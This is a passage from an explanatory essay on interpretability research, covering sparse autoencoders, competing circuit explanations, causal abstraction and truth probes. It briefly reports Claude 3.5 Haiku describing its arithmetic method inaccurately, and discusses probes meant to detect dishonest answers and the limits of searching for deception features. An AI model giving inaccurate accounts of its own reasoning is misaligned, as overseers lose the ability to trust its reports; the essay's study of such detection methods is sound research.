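| (0.5, −0.87) | rain + cold | sleet |
| (−1, 0) | wind + cold | blizzard |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations without error, but they differ in which activations are simple and which are compounds. An activation represented by a single feature in either dictionary is represented by two in the other.

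The labels the inspectors added make the rain dictionary seem obviously right, since nobody would describe plain rain as a storm plus sleet. The only difference an inspector could find from the numbers alone is that the storm dictionary is rotated by 60 degrees from the rain dictionary.

### How a sparse autoencoder chooses

In practice researchers usually leave the choice to a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that they train on the activations of a large one. It has two steps, which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write as

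f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is an activation. The first step turns it into f, a much longer list that gives the strength of each feature, and σ sets most of these strengths to zero and keeps the rest positive. The second step multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, which is a column of W_dec, and adds everything up to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary. Training adjusts all the W's and b's to make this loss small:

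L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using many features, where S might be the sum of the strengths and λ sets the penalty's weight. TopK autoencoders have no penalty and instead keep only the k largest strengths for each activation.

With the right strengths, both weather dictionaries have no error, so their losses can differ only in the penalty. Let q be the share of reports that mention two kinds of weather. With the rain dictionary, the penalty is λ for a report with one kind and 2λ for a report with two, so the average is λ(1 + q). With the storm dictionary, these penalties are swapped, and the average is λ(2 − q). The rain dictionary has the lower loss if fewer than half of the reports mention two kinds of weather, and the storm dictionary does if more than half do. If exactly half do, the losses are equal.

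The method therefore selects whichever dictionary gives the shortest descriptions of the text it was trained on. That dictionary can be a reasonable guide to how the network divides things up, but it also depends on the choice of text. Two teams could study the same unchanged network with different collections of weather reports and correctly find different dictionaries.

A larger dictionary could contain all six directions. Every report would then need only one feature, even fewer than before, but nothing in the dictionary would show that storms and sleet both involve rain. Leask and colleagues make the same point with coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes need only six features, but an autoencoder with room for nine can give each combination, such as "blue square", its own feature and use one feature per picture instead of two.

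### Training the dictionary again

If large networks had one correct set of features, and autoencoders found it, then training an autoencoder twice should produce the same features both times. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on activations from the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The activations came from the same eight billion tokens in the same order, and the autoencoders differed only in their *seed*, which determines the random initial weights.

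An algorithm then paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. Paulo and Belrose measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights both paired it with the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. They found that 42 per cent of features were shared. For a larger model, Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, 30 per cent were shared.

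Many of the unshared features made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a written explanation of it accurately predicted where it would be active. The most similar feature in the other dictionary responded to short pieces of longer words. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

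This is strong evidence that one autoencoder doesn't give a full list of what a model represents, but weaker evidence that no such list exists. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the shape of the loss, which has many settings that no small change can improve, and training can stop at any of them. Two autoencoders could therefore produce different results because each finds only part of the same full list.

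Leask and colleagues varied the size of the dictionary instead of the seed. They used eight autoencoders trained on GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and two trained on a newer model, Gemma 2 2B. Earlier researchers had noticed that features tend to split as dictionaries grow. For example, a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into three in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. If splitting were the only change, a small dictionary would be a coarser version of a large one.

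Leask and colleagues took features from a larger dictionary and added them one at a time to a smaller one. Some made the reconstruction worse because the smaller dictionary already covered the same information. Others improved it by adding information the smaller dictionary lacked. For instance, the 1,536-feature dictionary had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the 768-feature dictionary had nothing similar.

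They also trained an autoencoder on the directions in a large dictionary to see whether the dictionary's features had parts. The feature for Albert Einstein split into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. A language model that saw only descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. But the parts accounted for only about 55 per cent of the variation among the directions.

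Leask and colleagues call a set of features *canonical* if it is unique and complete and its features cannot be broken down further. They conclude that no single size of autoencoder finds such a set, and are unsure whether one exists. They advise researchers to try several sizes and use whichever suits the task. This is sensible advice for an engineer, but it means that a claim such as "the model has a feature for Einstein" depends partly on the size of the autoencoder.

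### What recurs

The largest study of random seeds so far is more encouraging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature of one autoencoder turned up in the other 95. About 52 per cent of the features were stable, meaning they turned up in at least 95 per cent of the others, and about 10 per cent were unstable, meaning they turned up in 5 per cent or fewer. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the model was different and the requirement for a match was looser.

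The stable features also had a larger effect on GPT-2's predictions. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed some of them from the reconstruction and put the result back into the model, its predictions of the next token got much worse. Removing four times as many unstable features, to compensate for their being active less often, made only a modest difference. A "substring", such as a fragment of a word, came up in 39 per cent of the explanations of unstable features and 11 per cent of those of stable features. The stable features more often involved phrases, grammatical roles or groups of related meanings.

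A further check used a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. Almost no stable features appeared, although automatic explanations of the features could still score well. So a feature that recurs reflects something GPT-2 learned, but a convincing explanation alone doesn't establish that.

But recurrence doesn't prove that a feature is one of the network's real parts. An older type of autoencoder, which penalises the sum of the strengths, produced dictionaries in which 81 per cent of features were stable. It captured only 83 per cent of the variation in the activations, though, against 89 per cent for the TopK version with a similar number of active features. A method can give consistent results because it always simplifies in the same way. Agreement between different models is also inconclusive. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Junxuan Wang and others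 that found corresponding features in language models with different architectures, so those features are probably not accidents of one training run. But the models learned from similar text, and the features might describe that text better than they describe how either model uses it.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features tend to lie in the same region of activation space from one seed to the next, even though their individual directions change, so they are not just noise either. They used artificial data to show how this could happen. The data was made from 100 known features, of which 80 pointed in all sorts of directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time, but the 20 in the plane turned up in another dictionary only about a quarter of the time. The autoencoders kept dividing the plane in different ways, as in the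 weather example but with twenty kinds of weather.

The artificial data had a right answer, because the researchers had put the 20 features there, but the autoencoders' results weren't enough to determine it. Nobody puts features into GPT-2, so if there is a right answer there, it must come from what the rest of the network does with the shared region. That region was also much larger than a plane, with an effective size of around 60 per cent of the available dimensions, so knowing that a feature lies in it doesn't narrow things down much.

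Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, suggest that models represent some concepts as smooth shapes rather than directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for days of the week form a loop, and those for ages and temperatures also lie along smooth shapes. An autoencoder can cover a loop with many small features, each active for one stretch of it. An autoencoder trained from another seed may divide the loop differently. Bhalla and colleagues regard the results as "different but equally valid decompositions". If they are right, a given activation has a definite position on the loop, but there is no fact about whether the model has seven weekday features or twelve.

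### What a change of dictionary leaves alone

Changing the dictionary doesn't change the network, so the distances between activations stay the same, and so does the effect of replacing one activation with another. Bhalla and colleagues took the word "Wednesday" and the word "Thursday", computed the average activation for each, and gradually moved an activation from one average to the other. The model's output changed smoothly. They didn't use a dictionary, so the result doesn't depend on which dictionary is correct.

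Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, compared interventions with and without a dictionary on one small task. GPT-2 small received sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", which should continue with "Anna". Munigety ran the model on pairs of sentences that differed only in the names, and copied the output of a single component from one run into the other. Copying one component in layer 9 (the tenth of twelve) transferred the whole preference for the right name. He then trained an autoencoder and found fifteen features that each responded strongly to a particular name. With all fifteen removed, the model still gave the right name 98 per cent of the time. This is a small experiment on an old model, but it shows how an inspector could correctly conclude that a network keeps track of a name while misidentifying the features it uses to do so.

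Interventions don't always settle which dictionary is right. Subtracting (1, 0) from the stormy activation (0.5, 0.87) leaves (−0.5, 0.87). An inspector using the rain dictionary will say she removed the rain and left the wind, while one using the storm dictionary will say she kept the storm and added a blizzard. Both made the same change and will see the same output.

What the network does next can help decide between the two dictionaries. The wind detector responds to wind, storms and blizzards, and to nothing else in the table. An inspector using the rain dictionary can describe this in one word, while one using the storm dictionary has to say that the detector responds to a storm or a blizzard, provided there is no sleet. Both descriptions are accurate, but the shorter one fits the way this part of the network works. That is a reason to prefer it regardless of how often the training text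 mentions rain. But the same network might have another part that responds only to storms. Each dictionary would then suit one part of the network, and there might be no fact about which of them had the real units.

The network would still distinguish windy reports from the rest and act on the difference. Distinctions like this don't depend on the choice of dictionary, and neither does fairly coarse content. If one dictionary has a feature for Einstein and another has features for scientists, Germany and fame, both support the claim that the network is processing something about a famous German scientist. An inspector can test the finer question of whether it is Einstein or Max Planck by comparing the activations for the two men and swapping one for the other.

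Claims about how many features a network has, or whether a feature is basic or a compound, generally don't hold from one dictionary to another. The same problem affects any circuit that researchers describe in terms of those features. Claims that something is absent are the least reliable. If a third of the features in one dictionary are missing from eight others, then failing to find a feature for deception in any one of them is poor evidence that the model doesn't represent deception. This weakens the hope, mentioned by Paulo and Belrose, that researchers could list every feature in a model and so confirm that it "will never lie".

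Even a perfect dictionary would list only concepts, so Chalmers's warning about "kill" and "humans" still applies. A rain feature might well be active for "It is raining", "I hope it rains" and "It never rains here". Retraining the autoencoder would not show which of these the network represents as true.

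## Can one network be running several algorithms at once?

A dictionary of features can list the concepts a network represents, but not the order in which the network uses them or what it does with them. Those steps make up the algorithm the network ran. They matter to whether a network has determinate thoughts because "it worked out that Dallas is in Texas" is a claim about a step. Researchers have found small networks for which thousands of different accounts of the steps pass the usual tests.

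Some of this variety is harmless, because descriptions of different aspects of a system can all be true. When a shop till adds 36 and 59, you can describe the task (addition), the algorithm (add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens) or the hardware (voltages in particular transistors). David Marr and Tomaso Poggio distinguished levels of description like these in 1976.

Two descriptions at the same level may conflict. Someone who adds 36 and 59 in her head could carry the 1, or she could add 60 to 36 and take 1 away. Both methods give 95, but if she used only the second, it is false that she carried the 1.

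### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" and found two paths running in parallel. On one path, features for the approximate size of each number lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for the last digits lead to a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. The paths then combine to give 95.

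When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced the sum in that conversation, they found the same two paths as before. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that this mismatch arises because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such examples.

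The model's explanation is right about the task and partly right about the algorithm, since both methods use a memorised table of one-digit sums. They differ in whether the last digits affect the tens. You could test which method the model uses by replacing the feature for "6 plus 9" with one for "1 plus 1". If the model used the schoolbook method, there would be nothing to carry, and it should answer 82. If it used the parallel paths, the rough sum would still be about 92 and the last digit would be 2, so it should answer 92.

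Some interventions would not distinguish between the two methods. The same "6 plus 9" feature is active when the model works out the year of a journal citation from the volume number. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which shows that the feature affects the last digit. But 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1, so the schoolbook method would produce the same change.

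Other researchers describe addition differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a kind of helix, and proposed that the models add with a "Clock" algorithm. On a ten-hour clock, moving forward nine hours from 6 takes you to 5, the last digit of 6 + 9 = 15. The interpretability company Goodfire gave a similar account of Llama 3.1 8B in 2026, with several circles of different sizes. For 6 + 8, the model separately computes the sum's remainder after division by 2 (which is 0), by 5 (which is 4) and by 10 (also 4), and the remainders together help to pick out the answer.

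These are different models, and they may add in different ways. But a ten-hour clock and a table of last digits could both be true descriptions of the same model. The table lists which digits lead to which, and the clock explains how the network encodes the digits to get that result. Carrying the 1 does conflict with the parallel paths, because the two descriptions differ on what affects the tens digit.

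### Rocks, walls and what would have happened

All of this assumes that some things run a given algorithm and others don't. Putnam argued in 1988 that, on a common understanding of computation, this is false. Shagrir's *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* recounts Putnam's proof that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them, and an open system is one that exchanges matter or energy with its surroundings, as nearly everything does. Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor.

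With the right labels, a rock can be said to go through the same states as an automaton. Suppose the automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock lying in the sun is in a slightly different physical state each minute, so we can call its states over four minutes r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If r₁ and r₃ count as A, and r₂ and r₄ count as B, then the rock has also gone through A, B, A, B. The same method works for any other sequence of states, including the one a computer goes through when it adds 36 and 59.

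Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that implementation requires more than this. The labels cover only what the rock actually did, but an automaton's rules also cover what it would have done from a different state or with a different input. A system that adds would have given 94 if the second number had been 58, and nothing about the rock makes that true of it. For automata whose states have several parts, Chalmers also required each part to correspond to a separate part of the physical system. He concluded that, under conditions like these, implementing a particular automaton "places a very strong constraint on the system".

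Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended a weaker version of Putnam's claim. He argued that any open system, over a limited time, goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton running a particular program. He denied that the unused possibilities make the difference Chalmers needs. Bishop was arguing against the idea that a computer could have a mind because of the program it runs, and it would be odd if someone's experience depended on branches of a program that never ran. But the unused possibilities clearly matter to which algorithm a system used. Whether a system carried the 1 depends partly on what would have happened if the last digits had been smaller.

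Chalmers's conditions deal with the rock, but Shagrir's concern is systems that implement several automata at once. Suppose, for example, that a single unit adds its two inputs, each of which is 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes OR if every activation above 0 counts as "true", and AND if only 2 does. Both descriptions are correct for every possible input, so asking what the unit would have done with other inputs doesn't help to choose between them. Checking whether the next part of the network responds to any activation above 0 or only to 2 can help. But if one part does the first and another does the second, the unit serves as both OR and AND.

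### Matching interventions

*Causal abstraction* is interpretability researchers' version of the requirement that a system would have behaved in the right way under different conditions. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's states can be mapped to the algorithm's states so that intervening on the network has the same effect, under the map, as the corresponding intervention on the algorithm.

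To test this, choose a variable V in the algorithm and the part of the activations, h_V, that the map assigns to it. Then take two inputs, x and x′. Run the algorithm A on x, but give V the value it would have had on x′. Run the network N on x, but replace h_V with the activations it would have had on x′. The outputs should agree:

N(x, h_V ← h_V(x′)) = A(x, V ← V(x′))

The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of trials in which the model and the algorithm agree. Swapping Texas for California was one such trial, where x was the prompt about Dallas, x′ was a similar prompt about Oakland, and V was the state. After the swap, an algorithm that looks up the state and then its capital would give "Sacramento", and the model gave the same answer.

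Even a simple logical function like XOR can be computed by several algorithms. XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs, a and b, is 1. One algorithm computes P = (a or b) and Q = (a and b), then answers "P and not Q". Another computes R = (a and not b) and S = (b and not a), then answers "R or S".

| a | b | P | Q | R | S | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
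| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Causal abstraction can sometimes distinguish these algorithms. Suppose a network has only two hidden units, which compute P and Q. Its activations are the same for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0). But R is 0 for one and 1 for the other, so no map from these activations could recover R. The network implements the P–Q algorithm but not the R–S one.

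Now consider a network with two hidden layers:

- layer 1: p = (a or b), q = (a and b), c = a
- layer 2: r = (p and not q and c), s = (p and not q and not c)
- output: r or s

If we run this network on (0, 0) but replace p with its value from (0, 1), which is 1, then s becomes 1 and so does the output. The P–Q algorithm also gives 1, since P is now 1 and Q is still 0. If we instead replace r with its value from (1, 0), the network and the R–S algorithm both give 1. The outputs match for all the other swaps too, so both algorithms are causal abstractions of this network.

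The network computes P and Q, uses them to compute R and S, and then answers. Each algorithm describes one stage and leaves out the other. An inspector who tested only the P–Q algorithm would be right about the steps she found, and would be wrong only if she said there were no others.

### Counting the explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list the possible explanations and count how many passed the tests. They called two explanations incompatible if they had the same goal and simplified the network in the same way, but described different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

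Méloux and colleagues studied a network that computed XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. They listed every circuit in it and ran each one alone, with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for every way to read its units as logic gates so that each unit's reading was consistent with the readings of the units before it. They found an average of 536 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

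They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of units that matched the algorithms' variables under intervention. They found 159 mappings with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm.

These numbers make the disagreement look larger than it is. The network has only 18 connections, so many of the 85 circuits must be nearly the same. Under Méloux and colleagues' definition, the network with p, q, r and s also has two incompatible explanations, even though a fuller description includes both. The many readings of a single circuit are harder to dismiss, because they assign different logic gates to the same activations, as with the unit that could be OR or AND.

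Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one circuit reading, and choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one either.

Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of alternative readings, though only up to about four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which have to use the same units for a huge number of tasks and so may have less room for alternative readings, but the experiment tested no more than six gates.

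### When the map does the work

Méloux and colleagues matched each variable to its own group of units. This is too strict for large networks, where many features share the same units, so researchers usually let the map from activations to variables recombine the activations before picking out a variable. Most allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function.

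They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task. They assume, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that at each layer some activations lead to each possible output. Because the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can calculate from them the value of any variable in any algorithm. After a swap, running the same map in reverse gives activations that make the rest of the network produce the answer the algorithm requires.

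This is close to the trick with the rock. The forum post *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* points out that a plain list of whole numbers can "implement" any program if you match the first number to the program's first step, the second to its second step, and so on. All the computing happens in constructing this map. But the rock failed Chalmers's test because it would not have behaved correctly in other circumstances, whereas the networks in the proof do give matching outputs under intervention. Chalmers's other condition, that separate parts of the automaton correspond to separate parts of the system, would exclude maps that mix all the units together, but it would also exclude features that share units, which seem to be common in large networks.

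Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps on the Pythia language models, using the same kind of task as Munigety, where the model has to say which of two people received something. The algorithm they tested had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible enough map, it matched models with random weights 100 per cent of the time, although those models could not do the task. A model with 410 million parameters could do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a flexible map gave a nearly perfect match from the start.

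With linear maps, by contrast, accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. This is a practical reason to prefer them, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they lack a principled one, because networks may not encode everything linearly.

A map can also be tested on names that did not appear in its training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested one this way, the match was poor. A map that had found where the model records the order of the names should have worked for any names. This seems a better test than requiring linear maps, since it assumes nothing about how the network encodes the order. The proof shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

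### Many circuits in pretrained models

Researchers cannot list every circuit in a language model, but they can look for alternatives. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a circuit that does the same names task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections, and shared only 96. Each chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. When they repeated the search to get 20 circuits, only 11 connections appeared in all of them, and the average accuracy was still above 99 per cent.

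Their explanation is that a model's answer depends on a sum of many small contributions, and different sets of contributions can add up to nearly the same total, just as different handfuls of coins can make up the same amount of money. The total doesn't need to be exact, because the right name only has to score higher than the wrong one. Thousands of connections can form an enormous number of sets, and many of these sets give a total that is close enough.

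Earlier researchers had found backup components in GPT-2 that were mostly inactive until someone removed the main ones. Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are not backups of this kind, and that the model uses many of them in normal operation. One of their results makes this doubtful. When they removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections were still there. If the second circuit had been a working alternative in the intact model, you would expect it to keep giving the right name. Perhaps it needed the 96 connections it shared with the first, or perhaps it works only when nothing else interferes with it. Either way, a circuit's ability to do a task alone is weak evidence that the model normally uses it.

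How much two circuits overlap also depends on what researchers require of them. Using a different search method, Chen and colleagues found circuits for the names task that shared as little as 6 per cent of their connections. When they required the circuits to reproduce the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary, not just get the name right, the smallest overlap rose to 34 per cent. They suspect the additional shared connections have more to do with the model's other predictions than with the task. But someone who wants to know how the model produces its output, not just how it could have got the name right, has good reason to prefer the stricter requirement.

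*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), by Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, reports a broader study of five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, so that after "A B C D", some unrelated words and then "A B C", the right answer was "D". The researchers used five sets of words, four from different frequency bands and one mixed. They searched each model three times for a circuit with each set, which gave them 75 circuits.

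In the largest model, two circuits for the same word-frequency band shared 38.5 per cent of their connections on average, compared with 36.6 per cent for two circuits for different bands. Frequency therefore explains little of the variation that first made the models seem to have different circuits for common and rare words. Connections that seemed specific to one band gave 81 to 97 per cent as much benefit on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections that most bands shared were enough to recover at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

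Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped activations between inputs with common words and inputs with rare ones, and found the activations interchangeable. They conclude that the circuits do the same computation, and that the search picks one of many equivalent versions. To check that their method could find real differences, they trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The method found different circuits for the two rules, and those circuits could not replace each other. This makes the negative result for word frequency more convincing, though they did not examine individual features inside the components.

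A small study suggests that alternatives are more common when a model is unsure. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To reach the answer, Scar, a model has to identify Simba first. Yavuz picked twelve neurons for each question and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba". Doing the same with twelve random neurons never had this effect.

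Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. Often a few neurons were enough to change the answer, and sometimes two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. Such pairs appeared in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only slightly preferred the right answer, and in 4 of the 13 where its preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data and calls the result exploratory. One fairly mundane explanation is that a small push can change a close decision, and many sets of neurons can supply one.

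Yavuz's other experiment shows a risk with interventions in general, which is mistaking neurons that a model needs to answer a question for neurons that hold the answer. Setting twelve neurons to zero made a model much less sure of the capitals of countries, while setting random neurons to zero did almost nothing. But replacing the twelve neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries also had almost no effect, because their activations were nearly the same whatever the country was. The model needed these neurons to answer, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about any particular capital.

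### Redundancy, weak tests or no fact?

Much of this evidence suggests that the tests are weak. If an algorithm can match a network that has learned nothing, then matching a trained network is weak evidence that the trained network runs that algorithm. Stricter requirements also ruled out some of the alternatives when Sutter and colleagues used new names and when Chen and colleagues required circuits to reproduce the model's full output. Where further tests can rule out an explanation, the earlier results only left open which explanation was correct.

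Some of the rest is redundancy. A network that can reach "Austin" by two routes has both, and having both doesn't make its computation indeterminate. It may still be impossible to say which route was responsible for a particular answer. If Clouseau's knowledge about the hotel and his knowledge about the train were both active, and either would have been enough to convince him, then "both" could be the complete answer to what he relied on.

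The studies of pretrained models are mostly about where a computation happens, but someone who wants to know what a model was thinking usually cares more about what the computation is. If either of two groups of neurons can make a model answer "Simba", the content is still Simba in both cases. The thousands of connections that differ between Chen's circuits would matter to an engineer who wanted to disable an ability, because removing one circuit might leave others that could produce the same behavior. But these differences wouldn't by themselves show that the model had no definite thought.

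The small networks raise the more serious possibility, because the same activations in them fit different logic gates. Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. If two readings of a network also made the same predictions for every input and intervention, and the network's history and surroundings favoured neither, there might be no fact about which was correct. The question of whether Claude carried the 1 is different, because after "6 plus 9" is replaced with "1 plus 1", one account predicts 82 and the other predicts 92.

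## Can a probe find what a model believes?

Knowing the steps Claude uses to add 36 and 59 doesn't tell you whether it believes the sum is 95. Some researchers have hoped to find a more direct sign of belief, a direction in the activations that separates statements a model believes are true from those it believes are false. An inspector who found such a *truth direction* could read a model's beliefs even when its answers were wrong or dishonest.

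The obvious way to look for a model's beliefs is to train a probe on statements with known answers. But people most want to use the probe on questions they can't answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without known answers. They pointed out that a model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and that one trained on human ratings may learn to give answers that only look right.

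Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes both, and a probe converts each activation into a probability that the text is true. Nobody tells the probe which text is true. Training relies only on the fact that exactly one of them is, so the two probabilities, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", should add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the loss also penalises indecision:

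L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Inconsistency | Indecision | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers. The method can sort questions into two groups but can't tell which group is "yes", so Burns and colleagues tried both labellings and kept the more accurate one. They also subtracted the average "Yes" activation from the activation for every "Yes" text, and did the same for "No", so that the probe wouldn't simply detect the last word.

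Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers. Probes trained on the correct answers reached 83.7 per cent. In another test, Burns and colleagues began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions. This lowered one model's accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent but did not lower the probe's. The model still seemed to represent the correct answers internally when it gave wrong ones.

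### Any yes-or-no property will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss is just as low for properties that have nothing to do with knowledge. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z. Let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose a probe gives p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

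p⁺ − (1 − p⁻) = h − (1 − (1 − h)) = 0

min(p⁺, p⁻) = min(h, 1 − h) = 0

The second line holds because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. The loss is therefore zero, the lowest it can be. This probe classifies zebras and lizards as mammals, but not cats. Its answers are perfectly consistent and confident, so consistency and confidence aren't enough to identify what a model believes.

The proof shows that such a probe would score perfectly, but not that training would find one. A simple probe can use only what is easy to extract from the activations, and truth might be the easiest. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, using positive and negative film reviews. They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of them identified the added word every time.

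A more realistic prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, which the researchers also chose at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. Another version used texts classified by topic, and the prompt included an explanation that Alice always gave the wrong answer about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but did well on the other topics.

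Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probes may not have found Alice's opinion. When the prompt stated her opinion of a review, for example, a probe could have detected whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared in two places. But the researchers expect large models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, because this helps to predict what those people write. These beliefs are roughly consistent too, so a stricter test of consistency might still find some person's beliefs instead of the model's.

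Burns and colleagues' probes still did well on ordinary prompts, where the right answer may have been the most prominent thing in the activations. But so did a standard method that finds the direction in which activations vary most and ignores consistency. The consistency requirement, which was supposed to make their method a test for knowledge, seems to have contributed little to the probes' success.

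Levinstein and Herrmann tested contrast-consistent search on LLaMA 30B, using plain statements and their negations, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probes achieved a very low loss but were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time. In the last layer, their average output was 0.968 for statements without a negation and 0.035 for statements with one. The probes had learned to detect "not", even though the researchers had subtracted each group's average activations. Levinstein and Herrmann also note that the method could not measure a model's confidence. A probe that gives 0.6 and 0.4 can always reduce its loss by giving 0.99 and 0.01, however unsure the model is.

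### Negation and the unreliable uncle

Probes trained on known answers also work poorly on statements containing "not". Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on statements about several topics, such as animals and cities, and found that the probes also worked on a topic left out of the training. Levinstein and Herrmann got similar results with LLaMA 30B, then tested the probes on negated statements, about half of which were true.

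| Layer (of 60) | Scientific facts | Negated facts, no negations in training | Negated facts, other negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83% | 41% | 53% |
| 56 | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| 52 | 81% | 37% | 60% |

The probes in the last column were trained on the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies, and still did only slightly better than guessing. The middle column is more revealing because its probes did worse than guessing. If a probe is right 37 per cent of the time, you would be right 63 per cent of the time by reversing its answers. These probes often classified "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as if the "doesn't" weren't there.

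More examples of negation would probably help, but many other properties also coincide with truth in the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that a probe might detect whether a statement is commonly believed, easy to verify online or accepted by scientists. This overlap is hard to remove, because people can only label statements whose truth is beyond serious dispute, and those statements tend to have all these properties.

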